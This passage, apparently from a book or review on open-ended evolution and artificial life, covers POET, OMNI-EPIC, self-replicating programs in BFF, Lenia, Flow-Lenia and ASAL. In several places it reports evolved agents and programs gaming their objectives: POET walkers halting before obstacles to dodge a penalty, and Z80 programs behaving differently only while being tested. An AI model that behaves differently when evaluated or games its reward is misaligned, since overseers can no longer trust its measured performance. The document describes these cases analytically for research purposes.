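Wang and colleagues trained new agents from scratch, with the same training method, on courses that POET had generated and solved. On three courses, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best scores from five attempts each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling. The reward is again deceptive, because an agent that tries to jump loses points until it learns how.

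They also trained agents on a series of courses that started flat and gradually approached the target. This often worked for the easiest of the three difficulty levels but not for the other two. When they ran POET without transfers between courses, it solved no courses at the hardest level.

The comparison favours POET in two ways. The target courses were all ones that POET had already solved, and nobody tested it on a course chosen by someone else. Wang and colleagues say that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target. The agents trained on a graded series of courses also received only as much training as POET had spent on the target course and its ancestors, although POET had been training agents on many other courses at the same time. The experiment does show that these particular courses were very hard to solve by training directly towards them, even with a carefully built series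 of lessons.

### Enhanced POET and a new measure of progress

The first POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle up to fixed maximum sizes, and it measured novelty by comparing those settings. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced both the obstacle settings and the novelty measure. A small evolving neural network now takes each horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there, so it can produce more intricate landscapes as it gains neurons.

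The new version measures novelty by comparing the agents' rankings on different courses, so it doesn't need a list of obstacles. Suppose agents A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground. Their ranks become the numbers 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If slightly rougher ground gives the same order, its distance from the flat course is zero, so it isn't novel. If high stumps put C first, A second and B last, the numbers for A, B and C become 0, −0.5 and 0.5, and the distance is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.22. On the original obstacle courses, this general measure needed 82% more computation to match the results of the hand-made one, but it works for any kind of course.

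Wang and colleagues also proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, to track whether the system was still progressing. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every agent from the run so far, including archived ones, and if the system later solved it. This excludes impossible courses and those that an old agent can already handle.

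By this measure, the original POET stopped progressing after about 20,000 iterations because it ran out of new combinations of obstacles. Enhanced POET was still progressing at 60,000, although slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn. But they expect the count to level off eventually, since there must be a limit to the courses a walker with a fixed body can cross.

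ANNECS avoids a weakness of evolutionary activity statistics, which require someone to decide which components to count. But it needs problems with a clear test of success, so it would be hard to apply to a world like Tierra, where programs only survive or die. A rising count is also weak evidence of how important each new course is.

All of these systems still relied on a good many human choices:

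| Method | What people chose |
|---|---|
| Novelty search | The description of behaviour, the distance measure, k, the archive threshold, the maze |
| MAP-Elites | The performance score, the features, the size of the cells |
| POET | The kinds of obstacle and their maximum sizes, the limits of 50 and 300, the reward, the walker's body |
| Enhanced POET | A world made only of uneven ground, the acceptance limits, the reward, the walker's body |

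### Asking a language model what is interesting

A system that can generate any task faces a harder version of the problem with the open maze, because it could spend forever on tasks that are learnable but pointless, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. "Interesting" is hard to define in a formula, and in earlier attempts the search exploited the definition. *OMNI* (2023) instead asks a large model trained on human writing which tasks are worth learning next. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or choosing only those on which the agent was making progress.

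OMNI still chose from a narrow range of tasks. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the tasks as well. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed to learn, starting with a few that people wrote. A language model reads a few similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one in plain English, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Another call to a language model turns the description into Python code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code fails to compile, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.

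Before training begins, a language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. An agent then trains on the task, and a separate success detector checks whether the agent completed it. The archive records successes and failures, so later proposals can build on the successes and avoid tasks that are still too hard.

Language models supplied the obstacle encoding, the reward and the judgement of novelty, which people had designed for POET. Faldor and colleagues still chose the physics simulator, the prompts, the training algorithm and the robot, a simulated R2D2 with six possible actions. They report that the system kept generating new tasks and adjusted them to what the agents could do. In principle the system could write code for any task that a computer can simulate, but they restricted it to one simulator.

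Letting a model write the reward is risky. Sims watched his creatures, so he noticed that they were falling over, but perhaps nobody will look closely at a reward that a model wrote for one task among thousands. The success detector should catch some of the faults in these rewards, if it doesn't share them. The model's idea of what is interesting also comes from human writing, so it may overlook a useful step that no person would find interesting.

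Other researchers use language models to generate mutations, and since 2025 some have applied this to coding agents that rewrite their own programs.

### Building AI by hand or generating it

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, gives this line of research a much larger aim. He contrasts two ways to create general AI, meaning AI at least as capable as people. In the "manual" approach, researchers design the parts of an intelligent system and put them together. In the other, they build an AI-generating algorithm, which learns by itself how to produce general AI. Clune says such an algorithm needs three "pillars":

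- learning the architecture, meaning the structure of the neural network, instead of designing it;
- learning the learning algorithm itself;
- generating effective environments to learn in.

POET and OMNI-EPIC belong to the third. Clune worked on both, and on MAP-Elites, so he is not a neutral judge. But he argues only that either approach could succeed first and that both are worth pursuing.

The main argument for AI-generating algorithms is that a similar process, evolution, has worked once, producing human intelligence without a designer. Supporters also doubt that people can identify the necessary steps in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that microwave ovens came from radar research, and that the inventors of vacuum tubes weren't trying to build computers. POET is a small example of this difficulty, since it succeeded where a planned series of lessons failed. Clune adds that learning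 how a simple algorithm can produce intelligence would be scientifically valuable even if the manual approach proved faster.

The manual approach has a much better record in computers. Researchers chose image recognition and Atari games as challenges and designed algorithms that matched or beat human performance within years. Go took decades, but programs now reliably beat the best professional players. Evolution took billions of years and, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge, an enormous amount of computation. Even Enhanced POET needed about 12 days on 750 processor cores for a single run with a two-dimensional walker. People can also decide what a hand-built system is for, but nobody can know in advance where an open-ended algorithm will lead, as Wang and colleagues accept. They find this exciting, though it also makes the results harder to check for safety.

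OMNI-EPIC combines the two approaches. It generates its own environments, but people designed the language models that write them and the algorithm that trains the agents.

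## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

Ray started Tierra with an ancestor program that he had written to copy itself. An experimenter can instead fill the world with random code and see whether anything that copies itself appears.

### Random numbers and random instructions

According to George Dyson's *Barricelli’s Universe*, Barricelli seeded his world of numbers on 3 March 1953 with random numbers generated by drawing cards from a shuffled deck. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system, which originally had a row of 512 cells, in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. When a number n copies itself into a cell that already holds another number m, n also makes a copy m cells from its own position. For example, a 4 that reaches a cell containing −3 makes a second copy three cells to its left.

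Barricelli's rule made single numbers copy themselves, but nobody designed the groups that formed, whose members gave each other extra copies. In *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (Barricelli, 2026), the English translation of a 1954 paper, he concludes that Darwinian selection alone cannot start an evolutionary process like life's, and suggests that symbiosis is also needed. But even with symbiosis, his larger worlds ended in what he called "organized homogeneity", where one simple group took over and the row began to repeat itself. He reported that he could avoid this by using different collision rules in different parts of the row, or by exchanging segments between separate worlds.

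Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories used computer instructions instead of numbers. His 1996 system, Amoeba, resembles Tierra, but its self-copying programs appeared without a hand-written ancestor. Tyler (1996), in *Modelling of abiogenesis*, quotes a *New Scientist* report that 700 of Amoeba's 1,000 memory slots held random instructions at the start.

A later version had 32 kinds of instruction, chosen so that a random program would need nine essential ones to copy itself. If only one sequence of nine worked, a random sequence would match it about once in 35 trillion (32⁹) attempts. However, *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members each needed only seven of the essential instructions, because neighbouring programs ran parts of each other's code. If only one sequence of seven worked, it would be 1,024 times as likely to appear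 by chance as the sequence of nine.

### A language without input or output

Pargellis's replicators came from the random starting material or from mutations in programs that copied themselves imperfectly. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) claimed that theirs instead arose mostly through programs rewriting themselves and each other.

The researchers, most of them at Google, adapted Brainfuck, a programming language known for having almost no instructions. In their version, BFF, a program is a row of bytes called a tape, and it reads and writes on that same tape. Code and data are therefore the same thing, and a program can change its own instructions as it runs. Two movable pointers, head 0 and head 1, mark places on the tape. Of the 256 possible byte values, ten are instructions:

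- `<` and `>` move head 0 one place left or right.
- `{` and `}` do the same for head 1.
- `-` and `+` subtract 1 from the byte at head 0 or add 1 to it.
- `.` copies the byte at head 0 to head 1, and `,` copies in the opposite direction.
- `[` and `]` enclose a loop that repeats until the byte at head 0 is zero.

The interpreter, the software that runs the programs, skips all other values. A typical experiment starts with a "soup" of 2¹⁷ (131,072) programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In every round, the software picks random pairs of programs and joins each pair into a tape of 128 bytes. It runs the tape from the first byte for at most 8,192 steps, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. The software never adds, removes or scores programs.

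### One program overwrites its neighbour

A shortened version of a replicator that appeared in these runs has nine bytes: `[{.>]>.{[`. Suppose the software joins it to a program made of nine bytes that are not instructions, `abcdefghi`. Both heads start at the first byte of the joined tape, and each pass through the loop does the following:

1. `{` moves head 1 one place left. On the first pass, this takes it round to the far end of the tape.
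2. `.` copies the byte at head 0 to that place.
3. `>` moves head 0 one place right.
4. `]` returns to the start of the loop, because the byte at head 0 is not zero.

| Passes completed | Second program |
|---|---|
| 0 | `abcdefghi` |
| 3 | `abcdef.{[` |
| 6 | `abc>]>.{[` |
| 9 | `[{.>]>.{[` |

The loop copies the program backwards, but the program reads the same in both directions, so the copy is exact. The software then cuts the tape and returns two replicators to the soup.

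If the replicator comes second on the joined tape, the heads still start at the first byte, so the loop copies `a`, `b`, `c` and so on over the replicator's own end. On the fifth pass it overwrites its own `]` and breaks. A lone replicator is therefore at risk of breaking this way about half the time. Once copies of it fill the soup, its partner is usually another copy, so the order no longer matters.

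### How often replicators took over

A replicator is hard to recognise by reading its code, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues looked for the effect of one taking over. They defined a measure called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = Shannon entropy per byte − compressed size per byte

Both terms are in bits. The Shannon entropy depends only on how common each byte value is, while the compressed size also depends on repeated patterns. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits and cannot be compressed, so the measure is 8 − 8 = 0. If every program is the same sequence of 64 different bytes, the entropy is 6 bits and the compressed size is close to zero, so the measure is close to 6.

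The researchers also gave every byte a label that the software copied along with it. The number of different labels fell gradually from about 8 million to 3 million in a run without a takeover, but dropped suddenly during a takeover because most of the soup now descended from a few bytes. In one run, the researchers traced the labels back to a single program around round 2,355.

They ran each of these experiments 1,000 times:

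| Starting soup | Rounds | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |

The software also mutated bytes at a rate of 0.024% in the first experiment, but the second experiment shows that replicators can arise without these mutations. The short runs make it unlikely that replicators were usually present from the start. A replicator that is present at the start can take over within 128 rounds, as the hand-written one did in about 22% of runs. If other replicators survive equally well, at most about 1.4% of random soups (0.3% divided by 22%) contained one at the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and interact.

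### Random search finds them too

These experiments measured when replicators took over, not when they first appeared. In a follow-up that included two of the same researchers, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) separated the two events and described a direct test for replicators in *BFF*. The test runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the resulting offspring next to new random bytes, and continues this way for five rounds. The program counts as a replicator if its offspring reliably keep at least 48 of its 64 bytes.

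They then compared the interacting soup with simply generating random programs and testing each one:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
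| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

(The value 64 helps in a variant where bytes on the tape set the heads' starting positions. It can put one head exactly one program-length ahead of the other, so they are already aligned for copying.)

Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not unusually good at finding replicators, which revises the explanation from 2024. Interaction is still necessary for a takeover because it is the only way a program can copy itself into another. The team also tested whether replicators had to form in stages from pieces that programs had copied earlier. When they cancelled interactions that built up such combinations beyond a set limit, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

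Random search did better than the soup only when people adjusted it to favour useful bytes. With all byte values equally likely, it was about six times slower. When the researchers instead mutated existing programs at rates similar to the soup's, again with all values equally likely, the search took at least 200 million tests. The interacting programs in the soup shifted the mix of bytes in a useful direction on their own, which seems to explain their advantage over unadjusted random search.

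### Languages that make copying easy or hard

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a variant of Forth, a language that keeps its working values in a stack, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. Replicators also appeared in simulations of two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. On the 8080, they usually consisted of the same two bytes repeated.

No self-copying programs appeared in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. The language can in principle carry out any computation, including self-copying. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. When they put one of these hand-written programs into a soup, it often took over. Soups that started with only random code stayed random after billions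 of executions.

The researchers think the length of the shortest replicator matters a lot, though it is probably not the only factor. In the Forth variant, a single byte can copy itself onto the start of the neighbouring program, and about 500 programs in a random soup of 131,072 would begin with that byte. If a 25-byte replicator needed every byte to be exactly right, about one random program in 10⁶⁰ would contain it at a given position. Most replicators tolerate some variation, so the real odds are better, but probably still too low for one to appear by chance in a soup of that size.

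### What people still supplied

These soups had no ancestor and no fitness function, but the experimenters had made copying easy. BFF has instructions that copy a byte from one place to another. The software puts a second program next to the first and lets the first overwrite it, which Tierra's memory protection would have prevented. The Forth variant's one-byte replicator is an instruction that copies a byte 64 places further on, which is the length of a program.

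When the researchers replaced the separate programs with one long tape, BFF produced only trivial replicators without loops until the researchers started the heads some distance apart. They found no version of Forth that produced replicators both in a soup and on a long tape.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) argues that self-copying programs mainly copy a description, while the host system does the construction. In BFF, the interpreter determines what each byte does, and a copied tape needs no further assembly. Von Neumann's machine had the much harder task of building its offspring's working parts as well as copying the stored description.

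These experiments show that a replicator can arise without a designer. But someone had to provide a world where a short piece of code can copy itself, and SUBLEQ shows that a language can allow replicators without making them likely to arise.

### After the takeover

Evolution continued after replicators had filled the soup. On a two-dimensional grid of Forth programs, several different replicators coexisted after 20,000 steps. On the Z80, the first replicators copied themselves by pushing bytes onto the stack, and several variants lived side by side. Later, replicators that used the processor's instructions for copying a whole block of memory displaced them. On a long Forth tape, replicators changed but stayed broadly similar. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call their evidence for growing complexity anecdotal, and high-order entropy cannot show whether adaptive novelty continues.

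The same Google group added tasks to evolve programs that did more than copy themselves well. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) started with 524,288 random 32-byte Z80 programs, divided among 32 grids. Each grid had its own polynomial, such as a quadratic. Programs that calculated it correctly for three test inputs interacted with a probability of up to 1, compared with 0.3 for the others. Passing the test did not copy a program, so it still had to copy itself.

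The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for anything else, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Replicators that used the block-copy instruction LDIR needed only a few bytes, and the number of solved tasks grew after they took over. LDIR replicators also took over without tasks, but more slowly. They withstood mutations better, too. When the researchers removed LDIR and two similar instructions, a more complicated copying loop evolved instead, but without tasks it had not fully taken over even after ten million rounds.

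Cicala and colleagues also made a successful program less likely to interact if it took many steps to pass the test. Most programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer, but in a minority of runs, they evolved to stop early only during the test. These programs used a difference in one of the processor's registers, which held the test input (usually not zero) during the test but always held zero during interactions. Ofria's organisms in Avida had similarly used the unchanging inputs of his test environment.

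Solving the harder polynomials also depended on how the researchers arranged the grids. Programs that never interacted across grids solved only the simplest kind, straight-line functions. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, code from easier tasks could spread to grids with harder ones, and populations solved quadratics and cubics. Agents in POET similarly moved between obstacle courses.

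Novelty still had a limit, which Cicala and colleagues attribute partly to the programs' 32-byte length and partly to programs having no way to cooperate on a task. For comparison, they ran a version where the software copied programs exactly, so they could use all their bytes for calculation. Solutions in that version evolved by a narrower range of routes, but the programs solved more of the harder tasks.

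## Lenia and the automated search for lifelike worlds

The programs in Google's soups copied themselves but had nothing like a body. Lenia's patterns look like microscopic animals and can glide, spin and recover from damage, but Chan (2018) had not found one that reproduced when he introduced the system in *Lenia*. Researchers have since tried to make Lenia's creatures evolve, and to let AI models take over the search for interesting ones.

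### From the Game of Life to Lenia

Lenia generalises the Game of Life, John Conway's cellular automaton, in which every cell is either dead or alive. The rule counts the live cells in the three-by-three block centred on a cell. A dead cell comes alive if the count is 3, and a live cell survives if the count (including itself) is 3 or 4.

In Lenia, a cell's state A can be any number from 0 to 1, and its neighbourhood is a large disc. A set of weights called the kernel, K, determines how much each neighbour counts. The simplest kernel is a soft ring, which gives most weight to cells halfway to the edge of the disc and none to the central cell. The weights add up to 1. Each update has three stages:

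- Potential: U = the sum of K × A over the disc.
- Growth: G(U) = 2 × exp(−(U − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1. This is 1 when U equals μ and approaches −1 when U is far from μ.
- New state: A + Δt × G(U), cut off at 0 and 1.

Chan's best-known creature, a gliding disc called Orbium, lives in a world where μ = 0.15, σ = 0.016 and Δt = 0.1. Suppose a cell in that world has state 0.5, with 40% of the kernel's weight on cells with state 0.4 and the rest on empty cells. The potential is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the growth is 2 × exp(−0.01² / (2 × 0.016²)) − 1 = 0.645, and the new state is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.645 = 0.5645. If a slightly fuller neighbourhood raised the potential to 0.20, the growth would be −0.985 and the cell would fall to about 0.40. Cells grow only when the potential is between about 0.131 and 0.169, so they fade when their neighbourhood is too full or too empty.

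This rule gave Chan creatures that stay still, rotate, or travel in straight lines or circles. Some "walk" by moving their left and right halves alternately, and others keep changing from one shape to another. When two Orbium collide, they may bounce off, fuse, destroy each other or start growing without stopping. Chan also reduced an Orbium to a coarse grid and enlarged it again, and the blocky result regained its smooth shape. He says he does not know exactly how the patterns hold together, but he noticed that symmetrical ones tend to stay in place and lopsided ones tend to move.

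Lenia is less smooth than it looks because its software advances in small time steps. It uses the Euler method, whose errors Sims's swimmers had exploited. Chan expected the creatures to approach an ideal form as the steps got shorter, and his measurements of Orbium did level off. But *Continuous Game of Life* (2026) reports later findings that Lenia's gliders tend to become unstable and vanish as the steps shrink toward zero. This dependence on step size matters less than the Euler errors did for Sims, who wanted realistic water, because Lenia imitates no particular physics and the step size can count as part of its rule. The same paper presents a simpler model with continuous time, in which patterns both move and replicate.

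### Why the early creatures did not evolve

Chan catalogued more than 400 species in 18 families. He found many of them by interactive evolution, in which a person does the mutation and selection. He changed a setting or edited a creature, watched the result and saved anything promising. His criteria were survival, long-term stability, beauty and novelty. He also wrote a program that varied the settings and recorded whatever survived, but he considered automatic exploration ineffective without software that could recognise patterns.

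The creatures could not evolve by themselves because every cell in a Lenia world follows the same rule, and most species need a rule of their own. With μ at 0.3, for example, the five species of one group all live in a narrow range of σ, from 0.0393 to 0.0515. Species that need different settings can't meet, so they can't compete. A creature also carries no description that it could pass on with changes. Later versions, such as those in *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (2020), added more dimensions, kernels and channels (separate layers of matter that affect one another). Researchers found creatures that replicate in these versions, but the offspring still have little to inherit because they all share one rule.

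Maxence Faldor and Antoine Cully automated the selection in *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity* (2024). They used MAP-Elites to fill a grid with creatures that differed in properties such as mass and speed. The selection still took place outside the creatures' world, as it had when Chan did it by hand.

### Matter that carries its own rules

Erwan Plantec and colleagues, including Chan, moved selection into the world by making two changes, which they describe in *Flow-Lenia*.

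The first is conservation of mass. In Lenia, the cell in the example gains 0.0645 from nowhere. In Flow-Lenia, matter can only move. The software computes the growth map as before but treats it as a map of how attractive each place is, and matter flows towards more attractive places. A second force pushes matter out of crowded places:

flow = (1 − α) × (slope of attractiveness) − α × (slope of density)

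Here α is (local mass / critical mass)², up to a maximum of 1. At half the critical mass, α is 0.25, so attraction has three times the weight of the outward push. The software then moves each cell's matter to its destination, spreads it over a small square and divides all of it among the cells that the square overlaps, in proportion to the area of overlap.

Creatures in Flow-Lenia therefore can't fade away or explode. Plantec and colleagues ran the same 105 random rules in Lenia and Flow-Lenia. Most produced compact creatures in Flow-Lenia and empty or exploding patterns in Lenia. When they used an evolutionary algorithm to search for patterns that moved fast in one direction, every pattern it found in Lenia exploded.

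Their other change lets matter carry part of the rule. In the main simulations the world has 45 kernels, and each cell's matter carries one number for each kernel, which sets how strongly that kernel affects it. This lets two creatures with different numbers live side by side. The kernels are the same everywhere, because varying them from place to place would make the simulation too slow.

When matter with different numbers flows into one cell, the software picks one set of numbers at random and gives it to all the matter there. The chance of picking a set rises with the exponential of its incoming mass. If 0.6 units arrive from one creature and 0.2 from another, then, counting only those two, the software picks the first creature's numbers with probability e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^0.2), or about 60%. The creature whose numbers are picked gets all 0.8 units. Because the total is fixed, a creature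 can grow only by converting the matter of others. Averaging the two sets would produce a new blend at every contact, so neither creature could take over the other's matter.

Mutations change the numbers in random patches of ten by ten cells, because a mutant the size of one cell would usually lose to its neighbours at once. This gives Flow-Lenia variation, inheritance and implicit selection. Sets of numbers reproduce by spreading through matter, but a creature need not have offspring in the ordinary sense.

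### What the activity measures found

Plantec and colleagues started each world with 64 random creatures and ran it for 500,000 steps, using five random seeds for each setting. Two results suggest competition. The sets of numbers formed branching trees, some of whose branches died out, rather than drifting evenly in all directions. A higher mutation rate also increased the number of coexisting sets less than proportionally, and that number soon levelled off.

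They measured evolutionary activity in two ways, counting each distinct set of numbers as a species. One measure adds each species' mass to that species' counter at every step. The other counts only increases in a species' share of the total mass, so a rise from 10% to 15% adds the total mass times 0.05². Both measures grew roughly linearly over time and were lower at higher mutation rates.

The steady growth of the mass-based measure is weak evidence of continuing evolution. When total mass is constant, the measure would grow fastest in a world where nothing changed, because every step adds the same amount and no extinction subtracts anything. The other measure avoids this problem, but it gives an increase due to luck the same weight as one due to an advantage.

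The team also tried two less uniform worlds. In one, creatures steadily lost mass and had to find food or take matter from others. In the other, the software regularly removed patches of matter and added new random creatures in one corner. Based on theories of life's origin, the researchers expected more evolutionary activity in both worlds, and both had more by the raw figures. But total mass affects the measures, and it varied in these worlds. After the researchers divided by total mass, the order reversed. The plain world had the most activity on average, although the food world had caught up by the end. The world with regular removals had by far the least activity, and also the least diversity, even though it was the only one where the software added new creatures.

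Plantec and colleagues think their definition of a species may be partly responsible. Two sets of numbers that differ only slightly count as two species even if the creatures behave identically, and some stable structures that look like one creature contain several sets. They suggest counting clusters of similar sets in future.

### Searching for worlds with an image model

Even in Flow-Lenia, people still choose the kernels, and some choices produce only tiny dots whose behaviour is hard to follow. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, let an AI model judge the worlds. Their method, ASAL, mostly uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and a picture and a phrase that fit each other get similar lists. ASAL runs a world, gives CLIP pictures of it,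 and adjusts the world's settings to do one of three things:

- Match a description: maximise the average similarity between the pictures and a written prompt.
- Keep changing: for each picture, find the most similar earlier picture from the same world, and minimise the average of these highest similarities.
- Differ from one another: for each world in a set, find the most similar other world, and again minimise the average.

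Suppose the second picture of a world has a similarity of 0.8 to the first, and the third has a similarity of 0.7 to the first and 0.9 to the second. The highest similarity to an earlier picture is 0.8 for the second picture and 0.9 for the third, so the average is 0.85. A world that alternates between two scenes does badly, because every picture from the third on exactly matches an earlier one.

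The search can also use a sequence of prompts. Kumar and colleagues asked for "one cell" followed by "two cells", and the search found a rule under which a cell divides. In a world of simple attracting and repelling particles, they searched for "a caterpillar" and found that making one took at least 1,000 particles. The search only required a shape that CLIP associates with the word, so the caterpillar doesn't have to eat or reproduce.

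To find worlds that keep changing, the researchers tested every variant of the Game of Life that depends only on a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. A rule specifies which of the nine possible counts cause birth and which allow survival, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules. They ran each rule for 2,048 steps from 256 random starts. Conway's rule ranked in the top 5%. That is encouraging, because people have found the rule interesting for decades, but as many as 13,000 rules could still rank above it. The researchers did not run this search in Lenia, because early experiments suggested that Lenia had difficulty sustaining novelty. They did use Lenia for the search for differences, and found many unfamiliar creatures resembling cells and bacteria.

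### A second model proposes the next target

Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, extended ASAL so that people choose only the first prompt. A second model, Gemma 3, takes a video of the resulting Lenia world and generates the next prompt. ASAL then adjusts the world to match it, starting from the previous settings. The team ran eight rounds from each of nine starting prompts, including "a microbe" and "a pepperoni pizza". One version optimized the world to match only the latest prompt, while the other optimized it to match all the prompts so far, in order, within a single run.

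They scored novelty as 1 minus the similarity to the most similar earlier frame of the same run:

| | Latest target only | All targets so far |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty score | 0.052 ± 0.002 | 0.049 ± 0.002 |
| Change from first round to last | +0.009 ± 0.004 | +0.002 ± 0.004 |
| Starting prompts for which the score rose | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Aiming at the latest target increased novelty slightly over the first round, which is effectively plain ASAL. Aiming at all the targets made no clear difference. The pizza prompt tied for the highest average in both versions.

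The version with the higher scores also had less continuity. In one run, a purple glider from the first round had disappeared by the second, and later rounds looked nothing like it. The other version produced sequences that were easier to follow, such as a microbe that became a cluster and then began to move, but it sometimes got stuck. In a run that started from "a flower", Gemma proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds. Some patterns also vanished permanently. Flow-Lenia would prevent this, but Baid and colleagues saw nothing interesting in their preliminary runs with it.

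### Visual novelty and adaptation

A model trained on images that people put online can estimate whether a world looks new to people, but not whether anything in it is better adapted. A changing texture may look new even if it contains no creatures. In Tierra, resistance to parasites affected which programs survived, but an image model would probably detect no important difference between the resistant hosts and their ancestors.

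Kumar and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that open-endedness always depends on an observer. Any measure of novelty needs a way to represent what it compares, and they use CLIP's representation as a stand-in for a person's. In their view, formulas for complexity nearly always miss what people mean by the word, whereas large models represent images in ways that often resemble human perception. They also compared CLIP with an image-only model and with raw pixels in the search for differences. The variety found with either model looked more meaningful to people than the variety found with pixels.

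This is a good defence against the charge of triviality. CLIP would probably represent random static the same way from one moment to the next, so static should score badly. It also fails the observer-based definition by Hughes and colleagues. But the defence supports only the claim that the worlds stay interesting to look at. The comparison with pixels relies on the researchers' own visual judgement and doesn't measure survival or reproduction.

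### A formula instead of a judge

Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026) object in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* that a neural network's judgements are a black box, and offer an explicit formula instead. Their software follows small parcels of matter and measures how differently they move in each short window of time. If a share p of the parcels moves one way and the rest another, this difference is 2p(1 − p) times the distance between the two kinds of movement, so it is greatest when the parcels split evenly.

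The score depends on how this difference changes over time. The software averages the record over longer and longer periods and measures how much detail is lost at each step. For example, suppose a record of four windows has the values 0, 0, 4, 4. Averaging in pairs gives 0 and 4, which loses nothing. Averaging those gives 2, so the values 0 and 4 are each off by 2. The squared errors add up to 8, and dividing by the sum of the squared values, 0² + 4² = 16, gives a loss of 0.5. The mean loss over the two steps is 0.25. A constant record, such as 2, 2, 2, 2, scores zero.

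In artificial test cases, still particles, random motion, a single moving blob and a constant mixture of two kinds of movement all scored close to zero. Blobs that split into groups scored highest. The researchers then used the score to optimise Flow-Lenia, and in nine of ten runs the result scored higher than typical random settings (p = 0.0107). A search can therefore raise the score, at least for the starting states and random events it used. Changing only the random events could alter a world as much as changing its rule did.

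Akhtyrchenko and colleagues also tested whether optimised worlds depend more on their early history than random worlds do. They temporarily divided each world with walls and compared its later course with that of an undivided copy. The division had a larger effect in optimised worlds in eight of ten groups, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0547). They still needed an image model to make these comparisons. They call it only a proxy and warn that pictures of artificial life may be unlike anything in its training data. They have not compared their formula directly with ASAL, and they dropped a claim that it produces equally rich ecologies because they found no way to measure this.

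The formula is easier to inspect than CLIP, but it doesn't measure adaptation either, since matter can move in complicated ways that give no creature an advantage. Flow-Lenia would allow a more direct test of adaptation. Someone could put creatures from late in a run beside their ancestors and see which gain mass, much as Ray did with parasites and hosts in Tierra. This test is impossible in ordinary Lenia for creatures that need different rules.

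## A minimal cell and robots made of frog cells

Biologists can easily compare evolved bacteria with their ancestors because they can freeze living bacteria and revive them later. In 2023 one team made this comparison for a bacterium that had evolved in the laboratory for 300 days. Other researchers had first cut it down to little more than the genes it needed to live, so design came before evolution. A project with frog cells reversed that order. An evolutionary algorithm proposed body shapes on a computer, and people then built them from living tissue.

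### A cell designed by removing genes

In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016), Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues wanted to make a cell so simple that they could work out what every gene does. Most of them worked at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California. They began with JCVI-syn1.0, a strain of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*. The institute had made its 901-gene genome chemically, copying a natural genome almost exactly.

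Their first design relied on published research on the genes and limited data from experiments that disrupted genes at random. They removed 440 genes that seemed unnecessary. To locate mistakes, they divided the design into eight segments and tested each with the other seven-eighths of the original genome. Only one of the eight segments produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

The team then disrupted genes at random on a larger scale, let the surviving cells multiply for more than 40 generations, and checked which disruptions were still present. At first they classed 240 genes as essential and 432 as non-essential. They called the other 229 "quasi-essential" because a cell without one of them could live but grew more slowly, so its descendants became rare. The first design had left out some of these quasi-essential genes.

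A second design kept them, and each of its eight segments worked when tested separately, but the complete genome didn't produce a living cell. The main problem was that two genes can do the same essential job. Removing either one is harmless, so both look unnecessary, but a cell that loses both dies. (Lenski and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed instructions one at a time from an Avida program.) The researchers put some genes back, tested again, and eventually produced JCVI-syn3.0, which has 473 genes. Its genome is smaller than that of any natural organism known to grow independently. The cell doubles in about three hours, compared with one hour for syn1.0.

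Hutchison and colleagues could not assign a specific function to 149 of the 473 genes, or about 31%. For 79 of these, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019), they could not assign even a broad functional category. The design therefore depended more on trial and error than on understanding, since the researchers knew what happened when they broke a gene but often not what the gene did. Thompson understood his evolved circuit about as well when he found which of its cells mattered.

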